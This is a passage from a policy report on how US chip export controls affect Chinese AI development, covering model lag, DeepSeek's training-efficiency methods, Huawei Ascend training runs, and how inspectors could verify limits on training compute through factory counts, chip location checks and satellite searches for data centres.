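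Several forecasts made since the November 2026 rule on rented computing power predict that the lag will grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027 because of scarcer Nvidia chips and American efforts to stop Chinese companies from learning from American models.

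### Why the lag doesn't measure the effect of the controls

To work out the effect of the controls from a seven-month lag, we would need to know how long the lag would have been without them. With unrestricted access to Nvidia chips, Chinese companies might have caught up completely, or they might have stayed seven months behind because American companies had more money and experience, and the data are consistent with both possibilities.

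The controls also left Chinese developers with a great deal of foreign computing power, through stockpiled, permitted and smuggled chips and data centres abroad. A short lag is therefore good evidence that leaky controls didn't keep China far behind the frontier, but we can infer little from it about what Chinese companies could do with only Chinese chips.

No one can reliably infer from a model's score how much computing power was used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train V4 Pro and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. If both figures are right, DeepSeek reached about the same level eight months later with a seventh of the operations. xAI's Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, scores lower than V4 Pro although xAI used an estimated 50 times as many operations. Better training methods explain some of these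 differences.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may account for more. A developer can train its model on the stronger model's answers to many questions, or use the stronger model to grade its model's work. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. As scaling01 points out, nobody outside these companies knows how much this improved their models. Chinese models have gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, but it is also easier to catch up than to lead, because the leader has already shown what works.

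Distillation lets developers stay close behind the frontier with much less computing power, but overtaking it this way is hard. It might also help explain the uneven results. The Decoder suggested it as a reason for Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. American companies try to block dangerous answers on that subject, so rivals would find them harder to collect. But Moonshot may have trained the model mainly for other tasks.

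Distillation matters to the backfire argument because it is a form of dependence that chip counts don't measure. A company that trains on Claude's answers still relies on an American supplier, even if all its chips come from Huawei. Anthropic can detect the accounts and close them, which gives it some information and some influence. If American companies shut out their Chinese rivals, the lag may grow, but the American companies will no longer see what those rivals are trying to teach their models.

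Chinese developers also have two advantages that the chip controls don't restrict. They learn from each other, and China has many capable researchers of its own. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and code, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A company short of chips can therefore build on a rival's model instead of repeating the work. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

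Published weights have helped outsiders see what Chinese models can do. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need the developer's cooperation. This kind of oversight depends on the developer publishing the weights, and it would work just as well for a model trained on Huawei chips. It can't be used on models whose weights are withheld, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which is available only as an online service.

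American companies also hold models back, which makes the measured lag too short. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161 on Epoch AI's scale. The first generally available American model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out on 23 April. Counting from February would add two months to the lag of any Chinese model that reaches 161. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks they spend less time on safety testing before release.

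Epoch AI gives another reason to suspect that the measured lag is shorter than the real one. Most leading Chinese models have published weights, and developers of such models seem to tune them more aggressively to well-known benchmarks than other developers do.

Benchmarks compare single answers and don't measure how many people or automated agents can use a model at once. Two countries with equally good models could differ greatly in how much software they write or how many experiments they run. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue exaggerates the difference in use because Chinese companies charge less. But a country with little computing power has to choose between serving more users and training the next model, and benchmark scores don't reflect that choice.

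### Models trained on Chinese chips

Reports that a model "supports" Huawei's chips usually mean that the chips can run the finished model. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results continuously for weeks, and a single faulty chip or cable can interrupt all of them. Once the model is finished, a small group of chips can answer a question independently of the rest. Tao notes that an open-source project lists support for DeepSeek V4 Pro on several types of Ascend hardware. This is evidence that Chinese chips can serve the model's users, but not that DeepSeek trained the model on them.

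The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with encouragement from Chinese officials. After persistent technical problems, it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model.

Other companies have completed large training runs on Ascend chips:

| Model | Developer and date | Chips used for training | Developer's account of the result |
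| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeleChat2-115B | China Telecom, September 2024 | Ascend | A language model with 115 billion parameters |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, April 2025 | 8,192 Ascend chips | Better than Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, competitive with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei, May 2025 | About 6,000 Ascend chips | Comparable to DeepSeek-R1 |
| GLM-Image | Zhipu (Z.ai), January 2026 | Ascend | An image generator |

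Pangu Ultra has 135 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and token, so the run needed roughly

6 × (135 × 10⁹) × (13.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out a year later. Ascend chips could therefore handle a training run as large as that of a leading Chinese model of 2026. But the same cluster would have needed more than nine times as long to reach 10²⁶ operations.

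The larger Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token, as DeepSeek's models do. This reduces computation but requires more communication between chips. Huawei reported that the chips achieved 30% of their theoretical peak speed on this model, compared with more than 50% on Pangu Ultra.

If Pangu Ultra MoE matched DeepSeek-R1, it was roughly five to eight months behind American models, because R1's score on Epoch AI's index falls between those of two OpenAI models from September and December 2024. That would mean training on Chinese chips delayed Huawei surprisingly little. However, the claim that Pangu matched R1 relies on Huawei's own tests, and DeepSeek's tests of V4 Pro gave much better results than CAISI's. In July 2025 an anonymous group also alleged that Huawei had based a smaller Pangu model on one of Alibaba's, which Huawei denied.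 Such disputes are hard to settle when only the developer has the training records.

Huawei's Pangu models support the claim that a good model can be trained on Chinese chips, but they don't show that China can do so without foreign suppliers. Huawei was using large numbers of Taiwanese dies and Korean memory in its Ascend chips at the time, so the Pangu clusters probably contained both. The engineers who designed the chips and wrote their software could also help the people training the model, whereas an ordinary AI company would have to wait for Huawei to fix a fault.

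### What developers say about the shortage

Chinese developers have for years described computing power as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller training run than those of its American rivals. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

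These statements could be self-serving, since a shortage helps excuse a disappointing model, and companies that want Nvidia chips have a reason to tell both governments how badly they need them. But the developers were also admitting weakness to customers and investors, and Beijing would prefer them to praise domestic chips. Tencent and Moonshot had just lost access to rented chips when they warned about the November 2026 rule, and their warnings are consistent with the earlier statements.

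A model can trail by only a short time even when its developer is severely short of chips. The developer can put its best chips into one large training run and get close to the frontier, while cutting back on experiments, turning away customers and taking longer to produce the next model. If American models keep gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, they would gain another 7 points during a six-month delay, which is roughly what Moonshot warned of.

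## Technical studies of training efficiency under limited compute

If Epoch AI's rough estimates are right, DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level with about a seventh of the operations that OpenAI used. DeepSeek's methods save a lot of computing power, and American developers can use nearly all of them too. Critics of the controls often credit scarcity for such results, since a company that can't buy enough chips has to find methods that need fewer, but only some of DeepSeek's methods address a limit of the controlled chips. Better methods matter more for oversight, because they reduce the number of chips anyone needs to reach a given level of ability.

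### What DeepSeek's methods do

DeepSeek explained how it trained its V3 model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 groups of parameters called experts. The model scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about

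6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much computation. The efficiency gain from using only some of them is smaller than that, because a model that used all its parameters would also perform better. Based on earlier research, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate the gain at about twofold in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

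Another method saves memory. A language model uses information about all the earlier tokens to write each new one, and it stores this information as long lists of numbers to avoid recomputing them. V3 stores one much shorter list per token and reconstructs the long ones when needed. This cuts the memory for these lists by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so the same chip can serve more users at once. The method helps much more with running a model than with training it.

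DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so when a developer scales a large set of numbers to fit that range, one unusually big number can push many small ones to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks, so that an outlier affects only its own block. It also moved running totals into a 32-bit format after every 128 additions, before rounding errors could build up, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

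The remaining methods deal with slow links between chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, with eight in each server. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with the 2022 rule. V3's experts are on different chips, so tokens must constantly travel between them. Without such methods, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

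DeepSeek therefore allowed each token to visit experts on at most four servers. It also fed batches of data through the model from both ends at once, so that a chip could compute on one batch while data from another was in transit. If communication takes as long as computation, overlapping them completely halves the training time. DeepSeek also avoided the common technique of splitting single multiplications between chips, which needs fast links.

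### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, a figure that made headlines worldwide in January 2025. The reported chip-hours are plausible, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates about 2.5 million using standard formulas for training compute. V3 was efficient, but it still followed the known relationship between a model's size and the computation needed to train it.

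The reported cost of V3 covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. V3's cluster would be about 4% of those chips. The hedge fund had also bought 10,000 older A100s in 2021, before the controls.

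Company accounts give a better idea of what experiments usually cost. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the computing power for V3, including experiments, cost between $25 million and $58 million. That would still be cheap, but a rival with only 2,048 H800s could not have repeated the project in two months unless it already knew which methods worked.

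### DeepSeek's models of 2026

DeepSeek used its later improvements mainly to train a larger model and to make its models cheaper to run. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about three times as many operations as V3's.

The smaller V4-Flash uses only 13 billion parameters per token and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Before the final stage of training, it beat the older V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests that DeepSeek ran, though it did worse on some maths and programming tests. If DeepSeek trained V3.2, which is the same size as V3, on at least as much text as V3, then V4-Flash needed at most about three quarters as many operations as V3.2, a fairly modest saving.

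The savings in running the models are much larger. In some layers, V4 merges the stored data for every four tokens into one entry and consults only the most relevant entries. In others, it merges the data for 128 tokens at a time. With a million tokens of text, V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the stored memory that V3.2 needs for each new token. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, stores about 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens would take up less than a gigabyte, according to *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026), an investment analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Using less memory is especially useful in China, where the supply of high-bandwidth memory limits the production of AI chips.

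V4 no longer needs the four-server limit, because DeepSeek found a better way to overlap communication with computation. Its engineers calculate that a gigabyte a second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations a second, and that faster links bring little benefit. Huawei's Ascend 950, at about 1,000 trillion operations a second, would need

1,000 ÷ 6.1 ≈ 160 gigabytes a second,

while an H800 running at full 8-bit speed would need about twice that. A chip with weaker arithmetic can thus make do with slower links.

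DeepSeek has also begun to adapt its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and on 30 September 2026 it released versions of its core programs for them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe this as an exchange, because DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips. In December DeepSeek published the system it uses to run models on Ascend (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

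Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training, according to Feng (2026) in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. James reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026) that a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train V4-Pro after DeepSeek had already trained it. Post-training took only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours, so this is a weak test of whether the chips could handle the rest of training.

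DeepSeek's next model, V5, will be the real test. Industry sources cited by TechNode say the company plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips (*DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026), and it may do so in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026).

### Which methods scarcity can explain

| Method | Main saving | Connection to the controls |
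| --- | --- | --- |
| Using part of the model for each token | Operations | None in particular; other developers used it before October 2022 |
| Compressing attention memory | Memory when running a model | Indirect: fast memory is scarce in China, but every AI company wants to serve users cheaply |
| Training in 8-bit numbers | Time and memory | None in particular; leading American laboratories already did it, according to Patel and colleagues |
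| Four-server limit and two-way schedule | Time spent waiting for data | Direct: a response to the H800's slow links |
| Software for Ascend chips | Time on Huawei's chips | Direct: DeepSeek can't get enough Nvidia chips |

Even the two-way schedule would be useful without the controls, because servers with unrestricted chips also have slower links between them than within them. The Ascend software is the only method in the table that would be little use to a company with plenty of Nvidia chips, and it does the most to make Chinese AI independent of foreign suppliers.

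DeepSeek also borrowed most of its methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations behind V3 and attributes five of them to DeepSeek. Even five may be too many, because companies tend to cite their own work.

A shortage of chips may have made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency and adopt other people's ideas sooner. Its founder's complaint about the chip embargo is consistent with that. But a company with plenty of chips also wants to get more out of them, and any rival can use the methods DeepSeek has published. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy them almost immediately. The controls could have prompted some of these methods without helping China catch up, because American companies can use the same methods on far more chips.

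### Whether better methods need more compute

Researchers have to run experiments to find better methods, so a chip shortage could also slow the search. Barnett tested this by estimating the computing power used in the original experiments for 36 innovations in V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, used a single machine with eight older Nvidia chips.

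Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow progress in methods in rival countries. The number of operations used for a typical innovation is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, still a tiny fraction of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates for China as a whole.

These figures are probably too low because Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, which leave out failed attempts and often the later work of confirming that an idea helps large models. The study also gives every innovation equal weight, although losing the transformer would matter far more than losing a slightly better way to split text into tokens.

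Gundlach and colleagues measured how much each innovation contributes to training efficiency. Earlier research had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without various improvements, and the changes they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The transformers' advantage grew from about 8-fold among weaker models to 29-fold among better ones.

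By extending these trends, they estimated that all the improvements together made training about 3,360 times as efficient for a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the scale of 2023, but perhaps only 20 times as efficient for a run of 10¹⁶. Between these two sizes, each tenfold increase in computing power made the gain about 2.3 times as large on average.

If future improvements work the same way, a country short of chips would have less computing power and would also benefit less from new methods. It might also overlook good ideas that show no advantage in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on computing power could substantially slow the development of new methods.

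This is weaker evidence about China than it first appears. DeepSeek-V3 has about 23,000 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in the experiments, which had 29 million, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation. Chinese companies also train models using well over 10²⁴ operations, far above the scale at which transformers become worthwhile. The finding probably matters more for universities and small companies than for DeepSeek.

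Some improvements also help at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classes the transformer and mixture-of-experts as dependent on large amounts of computing power. But it finds that even developers with very few chips benefit from other important advances, such as FlashAttention, a faster way for a chip to do the same attention calculation. It concludes that AI could keep progressing under hardware controls.

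Two papers discuss Gundlach's result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that most past gains favoured large runs but offers another possible reason: developers were increasing their computing power, so they looked for methods that suited large runs. If so, researchers who expected their computing power to stay small might look for different methods and find them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with modest resources catch up over time. Scale-dependent progress doesn't change its main result. Keeping methods secret could slow the catching up considerably, but wouldn't stop it in the long run as long as developers share some of their progress.

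The controls probably haven't stopped Chinese researchers from inventing good methods, but they limit how many ideas a company can try on large models and how much it gains from the ones that work.

### Access and performance effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. Through the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget, so those with the most computing power also advance.

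Suppose developer A can use 10²⁶ operations for a training run and developer B can use 10²⁵. Some ability, X, requires 10²⁶ operations in year 0. The number of operations needed then falls by two-thirds each year, roughly the rate Barnett cites, and both developers get the same improvements. The last two columns give the number of operations each developer would have needed in year 0 to train a model as good as the one it can train in the given year.

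| Year | Operations needed for X | H100s needed to finish in three months | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 | 9.0 × 10²⁶ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

B reaches X shortly after year 2, because

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years.

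By then A is still ten times ahead. B has caught up with A's old model but not with A.

In reality, developers also increase their budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4.1 times a year for notable models. If both developers keep pace with that, each one's position improves 3 × 4.1 ≈ 12.3 times a year, and B trails by

log 10 ÷ log 12.3 ≈ 0.92 years,

or 11 months. A large gap in computing power can therefore go together with a short lag, such as the four to eight months in most tests of Chinese models. It also takes a much larger gap to lengthen the lag. To double it to 22 months, the controls would have to widen the gap from tenfold to a hundredfold.

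Pilz and colleagues give reasons why the leaders' advantage might grow or shrink. It could grow if leading companies keep their best methods secret or increase their budgets faster than others. It could shrink on tasks that models can learn to do almost perfectly, because more computing power then adds little and the others catch up. It could also shrink if leaders publish their models, since others can then use them without paying for training.

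### Fewer chips for the same ability

Shared improvements don't change the gap between A and B. The column of H100s matters more for oversight, because a dangerous ability doesn't become safer when a better model exists elsewhere.

In the example, the number of chips needed for X falls from 13,000 to 480 in three years. That is below the roughly 760 H100s at which the November 2026 rule starts to require licences for overseas data centres. About 1,000 Huawei Ascend 950s, less than 0.1% of the AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, would also be enough, as would smuggled Nvidia chips.

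At realistic speeds, a run would need perhaps two or three times as many chips. The number of chips needed could also fall more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate progress at about 2.1-fold a year, and at that rate a run would still need 1,400 H100s after three years. If better methods help small runs less than large ones, the decline would slow further as runs shrink.

Any of these rates would eventually put X within reach of clusters that could easily go undetected in supplier records and satellite images. Export controls can delay this in China by limiting the supply of chips, but neither the controls nor free trade in Nvidia chips would prevent it. The leading developers would probably discover a dangerous ability first, which would give governments some time to prepare before others reach it. An agreement that limited the size of training runs would have to lower its limit regularly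 to keep covering the same ability, whether the chips came from Nvidia or Huawei.

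## Engineering studies of whether outside inspectors could see a domestic supply chain

An agreement to limit training runs would need inspectors, because neither the United States nor China would trust the other to comply. Several research groups have worked out what inspectors could do, usually assuming that AI chips come from a few factories outside China. If China made its own chips, inspectors would lose the foreign suppliers' records and any security features they might trust in American chips. They could still see large factories and data centres from above. With Beijing's consent, they could also count chips at the factory and attach their own instruments to them.

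### Three tasks for inspectors

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding undeclared ones, and checking how owners use declared ones. They start from the principle that inspectors must cover every group of chips large enough to break the agreement.

Tracking new chips makes it much easier to find hidden ones. If inspectors follow every new chip to a declared data centre, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Otherwise, they have to keep searching for as long as any factory makes chips they don't track.

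Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight published proposals. By their count, seven would send inspectors to data centres and six would track chip production, but only three would inspect chip factories. Records may be enough when the factory is in Taiwan and the Taiwanese government cooperates. For a factory in China, inspectors who did not enter it would have only Chinese declarations to rely on.

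### How big a hidden site would have to be

Four of the eight proposals limit the size of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest limit, 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵ operations, and the other two set it at 10²⁷.

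Suppose that a site has 10,000 H100-equivalents and that its chips average 40% of their theoretical speed. In a day they perform

10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ operations.

The same calculation gives the time that sites of other sizes would need to reach each limit.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
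| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

Inspectors could almost ignore a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents if the limit were 10²⁷ operations, because its chips would be obsolete long before it broke the limit. At a limit of 10²⁴, however, they would have to worry about a site with only 100. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore requires owners to declare any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use, so in their calculations a site reaches a given limit about 2.5 times sooner, and 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

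The two proposals with the highest limit also cap cluster speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s running at full 16-bit speed.

Better training methods would also require lower limits. If methods improved threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁵ after three years. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the lower limit in three and a half months, compared with eight years for the original.

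### Counting chips at the factory

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), an earlier MIRI report. It recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for data centres, partly because there are so few factories and partly because several data centres can work as one. The governments of Taiwan and the United States can demand TSMC's and Nvidia's records without asking China. The equivalent records for a Huawei chip with a Chinese die and Chinese memory are all in China.

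Inspectors would still know where the chip factories are. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex for anyone to build in secret in the next few years. But outsiders can see China's factories without knowing what each one makes, as the uncertainty about LineShine's processor shows.

Estimates made from abroad are too rough for verification. ChinaTalk puts the computing power of Chinese-made chips at between 560,000 and 1.1 million H100-equivalents. An inspector who had only this estimate couldn't rule out an undeclared stock of 540,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 54 sites with 10,000 each.

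Access to the factories would narrow this range a great deal, though counting wafers alone wouldn't be enough. At the 35% yield in Epoch AI's illustration, a wafer gives about 62 working dies for Huawei's Ascend 950, or 31 chips. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects for 2026 would then take about 34,500 wafers. If the yield were really 37%, the same wafers would give

1,070,000 × (37 ÷ 35 − 1) ≈ 61,000

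more chips, worth about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Yields often change by much more than two percentage points as engineers improve a process, so inspectors would have to count the dies that pass testing.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes factory monitoring, although Koopmanschap and Barten don't count it among the proposals with factory inspections. Monitoring would start when a factory makes the logic dies and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors could then check one count against another. For example, an Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight stacks of HBM, so inspectors would question a surplus of either.

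Scher and colleagues also expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large amount of HBM. This is already unreliable for Chinese chips, because Huawei's Ascend 950PR has no HBM and accounts for 43% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production. The draft's definition of a chip cluster would still cover the 950PR, because it depends on computing capacity as well as memory, but an inspector who counted only HBM stacks would miss the chip.

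The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers some precedent for watching factories. It let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, and weigh or sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are far smaller, and it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip can do, so inspectors would have to work inside the factory.

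The draft treaty requires a factory to stop making AI chips if inspectors can't track its output. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a halt in production as the last resort, and think it is feasible because so few companies are involved. However, only Beijing could order SMIC to stop. Other governments could refuse to supply it with machines and spare parts, but they already do much of that.

SMIC still depends on foreign chipmaking machines. ASML and other foreign toolmakers know how many they have delivered, so outsiders can roughly estimate the maximum number of wafers SMIC can process. Outsiders would gradually lose this information if China equipped its factories with its own lithography machines.

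### Following chips after delivery

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that the American authorities could introduce within about a year to check on exported chips. The methods rely heavily on exporters and private auditors because Avellar and Grunewald wanted ones that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could afford.

One of the cheapest uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that its maker has built in. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than

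(10 ÷ 2) × 200 = 1,000 kilometres

away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur got such a reply, the chip could not be in mainland China.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that software to check chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to develop, and that the servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. An early version has worked on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The method isn't foolproof, and it can't locate a chip until someone has installed and connected it.

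An inspector who used this method on Huawei's chips would also have to trust that Huawei had issued one key to each chip and kept no copies. American law can't compel Huawei to add the feature.

Random return requests are less dependent on the manufacturer. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If 5% of the registered chips had gone missing, a request for 59 chips would include at least one of them with a probability of

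1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

If only 1% were missing, it would take 299 requests. These numbers are almost the same for a register of 100,000 chips as for one of a million, so the method takes little extra work for large stocks. It would also hardly disrupt owners. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American computing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

Checking a random sample of registered chips can reveal that some are missing, but it can't detect chips that were never registered. BIS could build a fairly complete register of American chips from the makers' sales records. A register of Chinese chips would be no more reliable than the count at the factory.

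Avellar and Grunewald rate visits to data centres as highly effective but the most intrusive of their ten methods. Even visits can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Supermicro had conspired to smuggle chips and had deceived inspectors. Most of the other methods, such as checks on customers and shipping documents, depend on an exporter that wants to keep its licence, so they don't apply to a chip that never leaves China.

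The export controls may still help with a future agreement. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that governments could use export enforcement to test methods that inspectors would need later. Visits, video inspections and random returns could work for Huawei's chips if a treaty provided for them. Without the controls, BIS would have much less reason to develop these methods.

### Searching for undeclared data centres

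Epoch AI finds large AI data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it had located sites that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, a total that appears to be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI looked only for large sites with good public records, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden, and a government that wanted to find every site would find more.

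Epoch AI identified the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips, though it didn't always know where the chips were. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

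This bound is only as reliable as the estimate of how many chips exist. Nvidia's published sales make the estimate for its chips fairly reliable. The estimate for Chinese chips is uncertain by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, so the bound would weaken as China's share of production grew.

The evidence on satellite images comes mainly from one test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program to recognise data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten give neither the total number of sites nor the rate of false alarms, and a high rate would make the program much less useful for searching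 a whole country.

Heat is a physical reason to expect a limit of about this size. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Above 5 to 10 megawatts, operators usually remove it with cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have cooling towers. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about one megawatt and can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel.

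The number of candidate sites also rises quickly as the minimum size falls. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could hardly visit 30,000 sites, though they could visit a thousand. Pilz and Heim thought their count of large sites was probably too low, partly because it missed some in China.

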